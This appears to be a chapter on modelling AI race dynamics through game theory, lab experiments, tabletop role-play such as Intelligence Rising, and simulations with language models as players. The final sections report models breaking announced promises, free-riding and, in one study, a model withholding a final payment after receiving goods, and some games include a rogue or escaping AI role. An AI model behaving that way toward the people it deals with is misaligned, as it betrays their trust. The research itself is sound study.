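How much uncertainty is too much can be calculated. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten players 15. A unit of effort costs the player who makes it 1 and returns 0.05 to everyone, so withholding a unit saves 0.95. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w units wide, and the group is contributing just enough to be safe whatever it turns out to be. Withholding one unit then creates a 1/w chance of disaster, which costs the player 15/w on average. Contributing is worthwhile only if

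w < 15/0.95, or about 16

Players would cooperate if they knew the danger threshold lay between 145 and 155, but not if it could be anywhere from 140 to 160. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a dividing line in the laboratory and found that behaviour changed sharply around it (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*). A modeller who includes a danger threshold should therefore test several ranges of uncertainty near the dividing line, instead of comparing only a known threshold with a very vague one.

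*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. For AI, this suggests that warnings about a dangerous level of capability could encourage some restraint even if nobody knows where that level is, but probably not enough restraint to prevent a disaster.

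### Whether people carry out costly punishments

In the treaty models of the previous section, punishing a cheater also hurts those who punish, so they may prefer to forgive. Fehr and Gächter tested whether people punish anyway. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per period. Each token contributed to a group project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens on it while the group as a whole gained.

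In one treatment, students could see what each group member had contributed and then pay to reduce others' earnings. For example, a student could spend 4 tokens to take away 30% of another's earnings for that period. Selfish players would never do this, so standard theory predicts no punishment and no contributions. The table shows the students' average contributions, out of 20.

| Group | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, punishment |
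|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members each period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students punished those who contributed less than the rest of the group, and they punished harder the further someone was below the average. They kept punishing even in the last period, when it could not improve how others later treated them. Sigmund (2007) recounts that contributions also rose in a later experiment in which players knew they would never meet the same person twice.

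These results make threats of punishment more believable than they are in the treaty models, but they apply only partly to a technology race. Students could punish the free rider alone, but developers that punish a cheater by resuming the race also endanger themselves and everyone else. The students also never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge on that person, whereas a government under sanctions usually knows who imposed them.

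Punishment can also lower a group's earnings even when it raises contributions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and whether players could talk. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 online participants. In the first and larger round of testing, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered average group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what a group gets if nobody contributes and 1 is what it gets if everyone contributes fully. Earnings fell because players paid to punish and lost earnings when others punished them.

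The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In some versions, punishment raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80, and in others it lowered them from 0.78 to 0.44. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of its effect. Without punishment, contributions were also far higher than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where they averaged 19% to 38%, so punishment had less free-riding to correct. Alsobay and colleagues argue that experiments which change one feature at a time miss such interactions. For a modeller with a small budget, changing one feature is still the clearest way to test one prediction, but the result may not hold when the other features are different.

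### An experiment with a prize, a disaster and an agreement

No published experiment seems to combine a private prize, a disaster that harms every player, and an agreement that players can join and break. *Effects of Intergroup Competition on the Collective Risk Dilemma*, by Guerra, Ferreira and colleagues, comes close. In that experiment, groups of three played a ten-round collective-risk game with competition between the groups. But AI developers share the hazard with the rivals they are trying to beat, so an experiment that models them needs competition within the group.

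*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) provides a suitable payoff rule. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster cancels the prize and imposes a cost on every player. In an experiment, four players could each start with savings of 40 points and compete for a prize of 100 points. A player who goes slowly would get one ticket in a lottery for the prize, and a player who goes fast would get two. Each fast player would add 10 percentage points to the probability of a disaster that destroys the prize and everyone's savings.

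| Number of others going fast | Expected points from going slowly | Expected points from going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 72 |
| 1 | 54 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 48 |
| 3 | 38 | 39 |

Each player always does better by going fast, but each gets 39 if all four go fast and 65 if all four go slowly, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If savings were 120 instead of 40, each player would do better by going slowly, whatever the others did. An experimenter can therefore change the type of game by changing only the savings.

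An experiment can remove each of the two forces that Gan separates in its own treatment. Giving every player one ticket regardless of speed removes the contest. Making a disaster destroy only the savings and prize of the player that caused it removes the shared hazard. In both the shared and the private version, a player that expects the others to go slowly must choose between 65 and 72 points. If such players hold back more often in the shared version, concern for the others is the likely reason. The experimenter would have to ask players what they expect, and could pay them for accurate guesses. *To regulate or not* (2019) suggests an intermediate case, in which a disaster destroys only part of a safe player's earnings. In its evolutionary model, unsafe play became more common in distant races when safe players shared more of the loss, presumably because being safe then protected them less.

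For the agreement, each player first decides whether to sign a promise to go slowly. Inspectors catch a signatory that breaks it with probability d and fine it 20 points, which come from an allowance that the disaster can't destroy. If everyone else complies, cheating gains 7 points, so a signatory should comply if

20d > 7, or d > 35%

The experimenter could run one treatment with a 20% chance of detection and another with 50%, and should also vary the rule for joining. If the agreement binds only those who sign, a player that stays out while the other three comply gets 72 instead of 65. The three signatories then get 54 each, and any of them could get 58.7 if it had not signed. Smaller groups of signatories are unstable for the same reason. If the agreement takes effect only when all four sign, refusing leads to a race in which the player gets 39, so signing is better if inspections are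 good enough. The model therefore predicts that only the version that requires all four to sign and has 50% detection will keep everyone slow, and the experimenter could register this prediction.

Players in a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation and the sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of groups that stay slow, the experimenter needs about 40 groups per treatment, or 160 people. Testing the four versions of the agreement and a control without one would take 800 people. Players should also go through several races with new partners, since people who have seen an agreement collapse may make a different choice about signing the next time.

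### What participants can show about firms and states

Experiments are most useful for testing whether a change in the rules changes behaviour in the direction the model predicts. If people given a 50% chance of detection and a requirement that signing be unanimous still raced, the modeller would have to explain why, and the explanation might apply to governments as well. The frequency of a choice is much less informative. Online participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, but this is almost no evidence of how often AI companies will, because the participants were competing for £2 and nobody else bore the risk.

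Experimenters can reduce some of the differences between participants and developers. Most experiments last less than an hour or two, but *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* uses data from collective-risk games in Spain that lasted 28 days, with one round a day. Experimenters can also have participants act for others, as executives and ministers do. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let participants elect representatives to play the collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, whose refusal to contribute pushed fairer players to make up the shortfall. Experiments in which people play only for themselves may therefore give too hopeful a picture of negotiations between elected governments.

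The disaster is hard to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who loses a little money can join another study the next day, so an experiment can't show how people act when a mistake is final. Participants also usually know the exact odds of disaster, whereas AI developers disagree widely about the danger. An experimenter could at least give players different private evidence about the risk and see whether they still reach agreements.

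The people who finish an experiment are a selected group as well. In the AI race experiment, 27 recruits failed the comprehension test and 87 ran out of time before the race began. The remaining participants understood the rules, which suits a test of the theory, but they do not run laboratories or negotiate treaties. Running the same game with company staff and government officials would show whether their experience makes them more willing to hold back or better at exploiting others who do.

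## Turning the model into a role-playing exercise

Participants in a paid experiment choose from options the experimenter wrote beforehand, whereas governments and companies invent their own options and may negotiate for months before choosing. A role-playing exercise brings some of this invention and negotiation into the model. Teams play the developers and whoever else matters, talk freely and announce their actions, and a facilitator decides the results.

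### What role-play adds and what it costs

The experiment proposed in the previous section offered players one agreement with a fixed fine and chance of detection. In a role-playing exercise, the teams have to work out for themselves who joins, what inspectors may see and what a cheater should lose. They also make moves that the modeller left out. The equations in earlier sections don't let a developer steal a rival's work, but *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams often use hacking to steal research in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race. A thief can catch up with the leader quickly without having done the leader's safety work, so theft affects both the prize and the hazard.

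Role-play can also include actors who aren't developers. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a simulation with about a dozen participants, whose roles included a US president, his chief of staff, one person representing everyone working on AI safety, and a rogue AI, played by the writer. Assigning payoffs to all these actors would be guesswork, but people can play the parts and explain their choices. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide as well as in what they decide.

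A role-playing exercise gives the modeller less control than a formal model. If a treaty holds in one game and collapses in the next, the cause may be the players, an early accident or a ruling by the facilitator, rather than the change the modeller wanted to test. The facilitator's influence is especially awkward. A facilitator who believes that treaties are fragile will probably make rulings that favour collapse, and the result then looks like evidence for that belief.

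Repeating the exercise is also slow. A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, and yields one observation. With about 40 groups per treatment, as in the experiment proposed earlier, comparing two versions of a treaty would take about 80 games. The makers of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, had players form a committee that advises the US government during an AI crisis, and ran the same scenario four times. Holding the scenario fixed restores some experimental control, but so few runs can miss common proposals. A proposal that half of all groups would make has a 6% chance of appearing in none of the four runs. Role-play is therefore better at discovering moves and motives than at measuring how often they occur.

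### The victory condition sets the payoffs

Whatever the facilitator announces as winning becomes the players' payoff, so no other design choice matters as much.

| Victory condition | Reason to compete | Reason to avoid disaster | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | strong | only for teams that might still win | losing teams gamble or wreck the game |
| Everyone wins or loses together | none | strong | nobody is tempted to race |
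| A goal for each faction and a common way to lose | depends on how far the goals clash | strong until a team's goal is out of reach | one hopeless team can hold the others hostage |
| Scores without a winner | depends on the scoring | depends on the scoring | players assume that the highest score wins |
| None | whatever players bring to the role | whatever players bring to the role | nobody can tell what a choice cost |

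Having all players win or lose together suits some questions. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, everyone on the committee serves the same government, so the exercise can explore how that government might respond to a crisis, but not whether its rivals would keep a treaty. Abecassis (2024) took inspiration for *Race to AGI* from Daybreak, a board game in which governments fight climate change together, and added rivalry. Players run American AI companies that compete for prestige and income. They can lose to foreign competitors, to a government takeover or to an AI that escapes control.

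A player can also represent the shared hazard. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes a version of the computer game StarCraft in which players can summon a more skilled player to help them. The newcomer may secretly be disloyal, in which case it wins only if everyone else loses. The proposal describes another variant as closer to reality but boring. In that variant, all the original players win if any of them summons a loyal helper, which makes the game boring because it removes the rivalry between them.

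### How Twilight Struggle loses the shared loss

Twilight Struggle is a two-player board game about the Cold War. If nuclear war breaks out, the player whose turn it is loses and the opponent wins. The blog post *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* explains that neither player wants to start a nuclear war, because a player who is behind may still catch up unless one breaks out.

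Under this rule, players still fear starting a war, but the war is no longer a loss for both sides, because one of them wins it. No outcome is bad for both players, so they have nothing to gain from arms control. A player can even win by manoeuvring the opponent into war, sometimes by boycotting the Olympic Games during the opponent's turn.

The blog post argues that the seemingly obvious correction, making both players lose if war breaks out, would break the game. A player who expected to lose anyway could easily start a war out of spite. If players instead kept well away from war to deny a spiteful opponent the chance, the game would no longer show the brinkmanship of the Cold War.

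### When a losing player stops caring

This is the familiar problem with semi-cooperative games, tabletop games in which players compete to win but can also all lose together. If only winning counts, a player who can't win has no reason to help prevent a shared loss.

A team can have reason to gamble even without spite. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning if it plays carefully. A reckless project would bring a 40% risk of a disaster in which nobody wins, but would give the team a 20% chance of winning if no disaster happened. Its overall chance would rise to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%, so it should gamble. A team that already had a 50% chance of winning should take the same risk only if the project would give it more than an 83% chance of winning if no disaster happened.

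A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence may realistically care little about the added risk of a disaster. But a company in second place still has customers, and its staff want to stay alive. A victory condition that makes that company indifferent to extinction gives it a motive that the real company lacks.

Presentation can help. A reader of the blog post compared two games with almost the same structure. In Castle Panic, players defend a castle together against monsters, and if it survives, the player with the most points wins. In Doctor Who: Time of the Daleks, players race the Daleks along a track, and everyone loses if the Daleks arrive first. The reader's groups were so pleased to save the castle that most didn't count their points. In the Doctor Who game, players who couldn't win tried to make everyone lose. This is one person's experience, but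 it suggests that a race track on the wall could make players more reckless than a picture of what they all stand to lose, even with the same payoffs.

Other remedies change the rules:

- Several players can win. In Nemesis, survivors on a spaceship full of aliens each have their own objective, and everyone who completes theirs wins. In New Angeles, each player only has to outscore one rival, whose name comes from a shuffled deck.
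- Points carry over. In the card game Hearts, a player who is losing one round still wants to lose it by less, because the points count towards the next.
- The leader keeps others in contention. Another reader of the blog post would respond to a possible spoiler by staying close enough for the opponent to keep hoping.

Separate objectives don't remove the fault completely. Nemesis players sometimes refuse to let the ship leave until the others help them, threatening that everyone will die otherwise. A modeller may want to keep such threats, since states make them too. The more practical task is to check which goals the teams can achieve together. If all the goals are compatible, no team has a reason to race, and if no two are, the game can again have only one winner.

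### Scoring each player's own outcome

*Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive*, a post by the LessWrong user Screwtape, calls games "cohabitive" when a player's success doesn't depend on whether the others win or lose. Giving up ten points to make everyone else lose twenty is a good move in an ordinary points game, but in a cohabitive game it wastes ten points. Screwtape once ran a stock market with play money. Because only first place counted, traders who were behind made wild bets near the end, even though those bets probably lost money on average.

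Yass (2023), in *Cohabitive Games so Far*, argues that the rule "most points wins" blocks negotiation. If only one player can win, any deal that helps you hurts me, so I should suspect every offer. In Yass's game, players score points based on the state of a shared landscape, and one may want forests where another wants fields. All goals are public. Yass thinks secret goals, as in Nemesis, make negotiation unlikely.

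Test players found it hard to care only about their own score. Yass reports that as soon as they saw points, they assumed the highest total would win. "More than one person can win" was much easier to explain, so Yass suggests giving players a score to reach. But a single target brings back the earlier problem, because a team that can't reach it has nothing to lose. Having several levels of success, with disaster ranked below the lowest, would avoid this.

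Yass's game also removes the pieces and cancels the score of any player who breaks a contract. This rule makes bargaining easier to practise, but a game in which the organiser enforces agreements can't show why agreements fail.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. It became a tabletop game at a 2019 workshop, and an online version followed in 2020. Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

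Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a fixed chart. Teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power.

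The chart ends with AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system makes the game end badly. This is the weakest-effort rule described earlier. If three teams each have an 80% chance of deploying a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is only 51%.

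The game has victory conditions for teams and conditions under which everybody loses. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum in a footnote. States can win by gathering power, so each has reason to fear the other's gains. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect deception in a zero-sum game, so some of the deception they saw probably comes from the victory conditions.

The findings cover 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of them. Three facilitators, who had also helped to design the game, each listed what they remembered. They then grouped their answers in a session led by a colleague who had run none of the games. They described how often things happened with phrases such as "common" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts. The table lists some of their observations beside features of the game that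 may have contributed to them.

| Observation | How often | Feature that may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other when research is public | almost always | companies outpace governments by design unless governments act early |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | in quite a few games | power counts towards victory |
| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | usually, in the few games that had one | the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply |
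| The United States struggles to nationalise a company | regularly | the attempt has to pass extra checks |
| A team delays deployment because of imminent safety concerns | never | deployment often comes on the final turn |

The last row is the strongest finding, because a report that something never happened depends less on memory than a report that it was common. Facilitators explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost every game, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players who worried about AI safety in their own lives deployed anyway. The timing may explain part of this, since a team that delays on the last turn gives up its chance to win and has no later turn in which to benefit.

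Agreements did best when teams started early, built trust over several turns and included strict verification. Hasty talks at the end usually failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report, in a 2024 preprint, that stopping before human-level AI to allow time for safety checks frequently led to better outcomes. This fits the treaty models but is weak evidence for them, because the facilitators judged how safe each system was and already believed that such checks help. The games offer better evidence about what players overlooked. Although deception was common, players rarely made auditing the companies a priority.

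Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper from their own memories. They also exchanged lessons as they went, so their impressions aren't independent. Most players were young, educated and well-off Europeans and North Americans, who were less comfortable playing China than playing Western actors. The researchers observed that "China" took safety at least as seriously as the United States, but given who played, this mainly shows how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. The game also has no teams for start-ups, which developed some of the most innovative AI during those years.

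### The Endgame and the cost of having few rules

In a second case, the facilitator had even more to decide. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026) comes from a game designer who took part in a test of The Endgame, an exercise that D. Scott Phoenix created for a conference with AI executives. About 40 players represented companies, governments, investors, the public and AI over three rounds, and a game master decided every outcome.

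Teams could take as many actions as they liked without needing money, chips or staff. The OpenAI team could release a new model just by announcing it, and the Chinese team could launch a cyberattack in the same way. Players couldn't predict what the game master would allow. The rules were light because Phoenix had to teach them quickly, but they left out the trade-off between speed and safety that is central to a technology race, since a team could announce a faster model and thorough safety work in the same turn.

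The designer proposes five resources: chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Computing power alone might be enough to model a race, provided that a team that uses more of it for training has less for safety. Intelligence Rising creates scarcity more simply, by limiting each team to two policy actions per turn.

Some roles had too little to do. The three people who played the public complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup, which the game never resolved. An earlier version had a European Union team, which Phoenix dropped for the same reason. Players were also unsure whether the AI team was a superintelligence or a group of humans misusing powerful models. The only two states left in the game, the United States and China, went to war early. The designer suspects that having only these two presupposes conflict, and would prefer several powers whose alliances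 can shift.

For the next version, the designer considers giving each faction its own victory condition, with everyone else losing if the AI reaches its goal. Having no victory conditions feels more scientific to the designer, but less satisfying to play. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a modeller can't tell whether a team broke a treaty out of temptation or boredom. An exercise without victory conditions works best when the players know their roles well enough to bring real goals.

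### A scoring rule with both motives

A few lines of rules can supply both motives and leave the negotiation free. In this invented example, four teams play four rounds. In each round, a team either pauses or races, which moves it one step forward and puts a danger counter on the table. At the end, the facilitator rolls a 20-sided die. If the number is no higher than the number of counters, disaster strikes and every team loses D points. A team's score is

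steps taken + lead over the average of the other teams − D if disaster strikes

Teams score for steps because the technology is useful, and for their lead because part of what one team wins is lost by its rivals. A team that races for one round gains 1 for the step and 1 for the lead. It also raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, so racing is worth 2 − 0.05D to the team whatever the others do. If all four race, their leads cancel out, and each gets 1 − 0.2D.

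| Points lost in a disaster (D) | A team's gain from racing for one round | Each team's gain if all four race instead of pausing | What the teams have reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | race, with nothing to negotiate |
| 20 | 1.0 | −3.0 | bargain, since each is tempted but all lose |
| 50 | −0.5 | −9.0 | pause, even without a deal |

Raising D, the severity of the disaster, from 4 to 20 moves the teams from racing to bargaining. When D is 20, each team expects −12 over four rounds if all race and 0 if all pause, but each still gains by cheating. The teams have something to bargain about only when D is between 5 and 40. Above 40, they hold back without needing a treaty, so the modeller learns nothing about treaties.

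When D is 20, three teams can also reduce their losses by pausing without the fourth. Each of the three then loses 1.3 points a round instead of 3, while the fourth gains 1 by racing. Players will probably spend much of the session arguing about that fourth team.

If the facilitator tells the teams that the highest score wins, they no longer have a reason to avoid a disaster. A disaster takes the same number of points from every team and leaves the ranking unchanged, so racing is the best choice however large D is. The facilitator can avoid this by comparing each team's score only with the scores of teams that played the same role in other sessions.

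### Checks for a playtest

1. Before the game, ask each player privately to rank three endings: their own team leads, a rival leads, or disaster strikes. If someone ranks disaster level with a rival's lead, either the player has misunderstood the scoring or the scoring is wrong.

2. Start one test with a team too far behind to catch up. If it wrecks the game, ask why, and keep that behaviour only if the real actor would have the same reason.

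3. Change D and nothing else. If teams bargain as much when D is 4 as when it is 20, they are probably following the story or the facilitator's hints, not the payoffs.

4. Ask one tester to break the game by racing every round, demanding a ransom or announcing ten actions at once.

5. Give the same written actions to two facilitators who can't confer. Wherever their rulings differ, write a rule or a table of dice results.

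6. Count what each role does in each round, and merge or drop any role that has nothing to do.

7. Let teams cheat through the same secret orders they use for everything else. Asking each team whether it wants to break the treaty may put the idea in its head.

8. Have someone other than the facilitator write down every offer, agreement and breach as it happens, in every game.

9. Use the random ending recommended earlier, then ask what each team would have done next. If several were saving an attack for the last turn, the ending is driving the results.

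## Using language models as players

Language models can take the place of people in an experiment or a role-playing exercise. A program describes the game to each model, collects its choice, works out the result and reports the new position. The main advantage is that researchers can run many more games. The makers of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43 games, whereas *Cooperation Without Adaptation* covers 3,950. Adding a player takes little more than a line of code, and the models can write down reasons for their choices. A program can also return a model to an earlier point in a game, change one word of the instructions and ask again, which would not work with a person because they would remember their first answer.

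When a language model plays a game plausibly, that is only weak evidence of how people or states would act. The model was trained on a great deal of game theory, so it can produce a textbook answer, and it has no stake in the outcome. A thousand runs can precisely measure how one model plays under one set of instructions, but they still cover only one player. The reasons a model writes may not be what led to its choice. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, treats them as generated text that shows which considerations the model mentioned before it chose.

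### Can the model follow the game?

*Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the two-player AI race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with people, as well as a version for three to five players. It first tested whether a model could follow the race by asking it 41 questions in several wordings, which produced 685 answers.

| What the questions tested | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Payoffs for a single round | 0% |
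| Recalling the rules | 2.6% |
| Scoring at the end of the race | 46.7% |
| Working out the current position | 63.0% |
| Updating the position after a move | 77.8% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 83.3% |
| All questions | 40.9% |

The model could recall the rules but couldn't apply them over time. When the question included the result of the calculation, wrong answers fell from 47.9% to 24.4%. The program kept the score during play, so these errors couldn't corrupt the record of a race. But a player that can't calculate an expected payoff probably isn't weighing the prize against the risk, even if its moves look sensible.

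Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered these questions. This small open model was not among the seven the study compared with people. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the test doesn't show whether those seven understood the race.

### Seven models compared with people

The comparison used 60 records of play from each of the seven models and 340 from people. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds and which feature of the race best predicted its later choices.

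| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | none stands out |
| People | 56% | rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | maximum risk |

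The predictions were poor for people and for the two OpenAI models, so those entries are only rough. GPT-5.4-nano doesn't play like people, although a modeller who looked only at averages would pick it as the best substitute for them. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns, people's records included all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing safety.

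The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its behavior changed much more sharply than people's did. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 12% to 15% of its decisions, whatever the risk.

Only the two small OpenAI models played in the larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model shows a steady trend, and the effect of adding competitors can't be isolated because the payoffs changed too. Under the study's formula, if every player chooses safe development, each earns 1 point per round in a pair, 0 in a group of four, and −0.2 in a group of five. A modeller testing group size should first decide whether safe development should become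 unprofitable as competitors are added.

### Rewording the same game

In one test, players received a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, which they could have worked out from the rules. Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed. Most of the difference came in later rounds, because each changed choice altered the position from which players made the next one.

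Another test presented the same game through eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed play by up to 34 percentage points compared with a plain description when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model, again from the Qwen family, had also failed the comprehension test for this version, getting 12.5% of position updates right. The result therefore shows unstable output and is not evidence of a strategy. The letters' meanings also switched between repetitions instead of being tested in every combination, so their effect is hard to separate from other differences between runs.

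Changing the description of a player's character had the largest effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. If a modeller tells a language model that it is a bold chief executive, the result will largely reflect that instruction.

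### More players, a known deadline and messages

Chupilkin used a simpler game to study conflict. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each player's best outcome is to attack a peaceful rival, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while peaceful. Each of four models played 20 games of every version against copies of itself.

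| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Players can send public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third player makes an attack more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because one more player might attack. If each model's players had attacked independently and as often as before, the chance of an attack would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The rest of the increase came from players attacking more often, as the share who attacked rose from 49% to 62%.

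The known deadline caused conflict in every game, and 60 of the 80 attacks came in the first period. Several models wrote that attacking in the last period was best and reasoned backwards from there, which is the standard textbook argument. People follow this reasoning less consistently. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment still contributed something in the last period, even without punishment. The result supports using a random ending in simulations, but it is poor evidence that governments would break a treaty immediately because it had an expiry date.

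The effect of messages is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Players could read each other's messages only in later periods, yet 33 of the 34 attacks in this version came in the first period. Most of the fall in conflict therefore happened before anyone had read a message. The prospect of talking may have made players more patient, or the changed instructions may have suggested cooperation. A version that promises messages but never delivers them would help separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the messages.

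The models differed greatly here too. Across all versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version but always attacked when it knew the deadline. Chupilkin shows that the order of the four results stays the same when any one model is left out. He did not vary the wording within each version, arguing correctly that there is no definite population of wordings to sample from. However, the test with P and Q shows that even a few equivalent wordings can reveal a fragile result. He does not claim that his results predict how states behave.

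### Shared pools and resources

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* has models play the collective-risk game described earlier, which is closer to a shared hazard. Each player has 40 units, and the fair share is to contribute 20. When the risk is zero, contributing helps nobody, so a player who cares about money should give nothing. The table shows average contributions under neutral instructions and under instructions that also say only the player's own payoff matters.

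| Model | No risk, neutral | No risk, own payoff | 10% risk, own payoff | 90% risk, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster even when the risk was zero. Extreme caution could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not at zero. When the instructions stated a goal, three of these four paid much less at zero risk, but Grok 4.20 barely changed. Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk. Under the original instructions, three models mostly identified which choice paid more on average at each level of risk, but contributed about the same amount at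 every level. A comprehension test is therefore necessary, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a model's choices will reflect its answers.

Testing only groups made up of a single model would also have missed a weakness. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, mainly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. The other five had contributed exactly their fair share, so the group missed the target if Qwen contributed less than its own.

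Language models aren't always this generous. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in an earlier simulation called GovSim failed to preserve a renewable resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of those failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. Better reasoning may not solve the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adds that they avoided paying to punish others. Whether a simulated agreement holds may therefore depend on the choice of language model.

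### Promises, contracts and treaties

Several simulations let models break their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned each player a public promise, and nine models broke these promises in 56.6% of cases on average. In each of ten rounds in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five wrote a private plan, made their own announcements and then acted.

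How often a model broke its announcements depended as much on the game as on the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split the bill, so each does better by ordering an expensive meal whatever the others order. It broke only 15.3% in a weakest-effort game, where each player does best by matching the others' effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game. The difference between the games is to be expected, because the first resembles a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt.

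Players can break promises often without exploiting each other. Llama 4 Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left its group better off. In groups of different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others ignored them, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

Enforcement helps language models cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that six models always defected in four social dilemmas when each was played only once. Cooperation improved most with contracts that moved payoffs between players according to their actions, or with a mediator that acted for everyone who delegated to it. Such a mediator can restrain a player on the condition that the others have also delegated, so no player risks being the only one to show restraint. Repeated play worked much less well when partners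 kept changing.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treaty-writing than these studies, whose players didn't write a treaty. Two players cross a board and need each other's chips to enter some squares. They can promise to supply chips for each other's moves and then break the promise, or negotiate a contract that the program carries out. Negotiated contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. However, neither player gains by beating the other, and automatic enforcement removes most of the difficulty of keeping a treaty.

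*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) lets players break contracts. GPT-5.6-Sol, playing a customer, complied in 83% of turns but broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. A modeller who measured compliance only by turn would miss how rarely the customer kept the whole contract. An AI treaty under which one side shares technology first could fail in the same way, so a simulation should run through both sides' last obligations.

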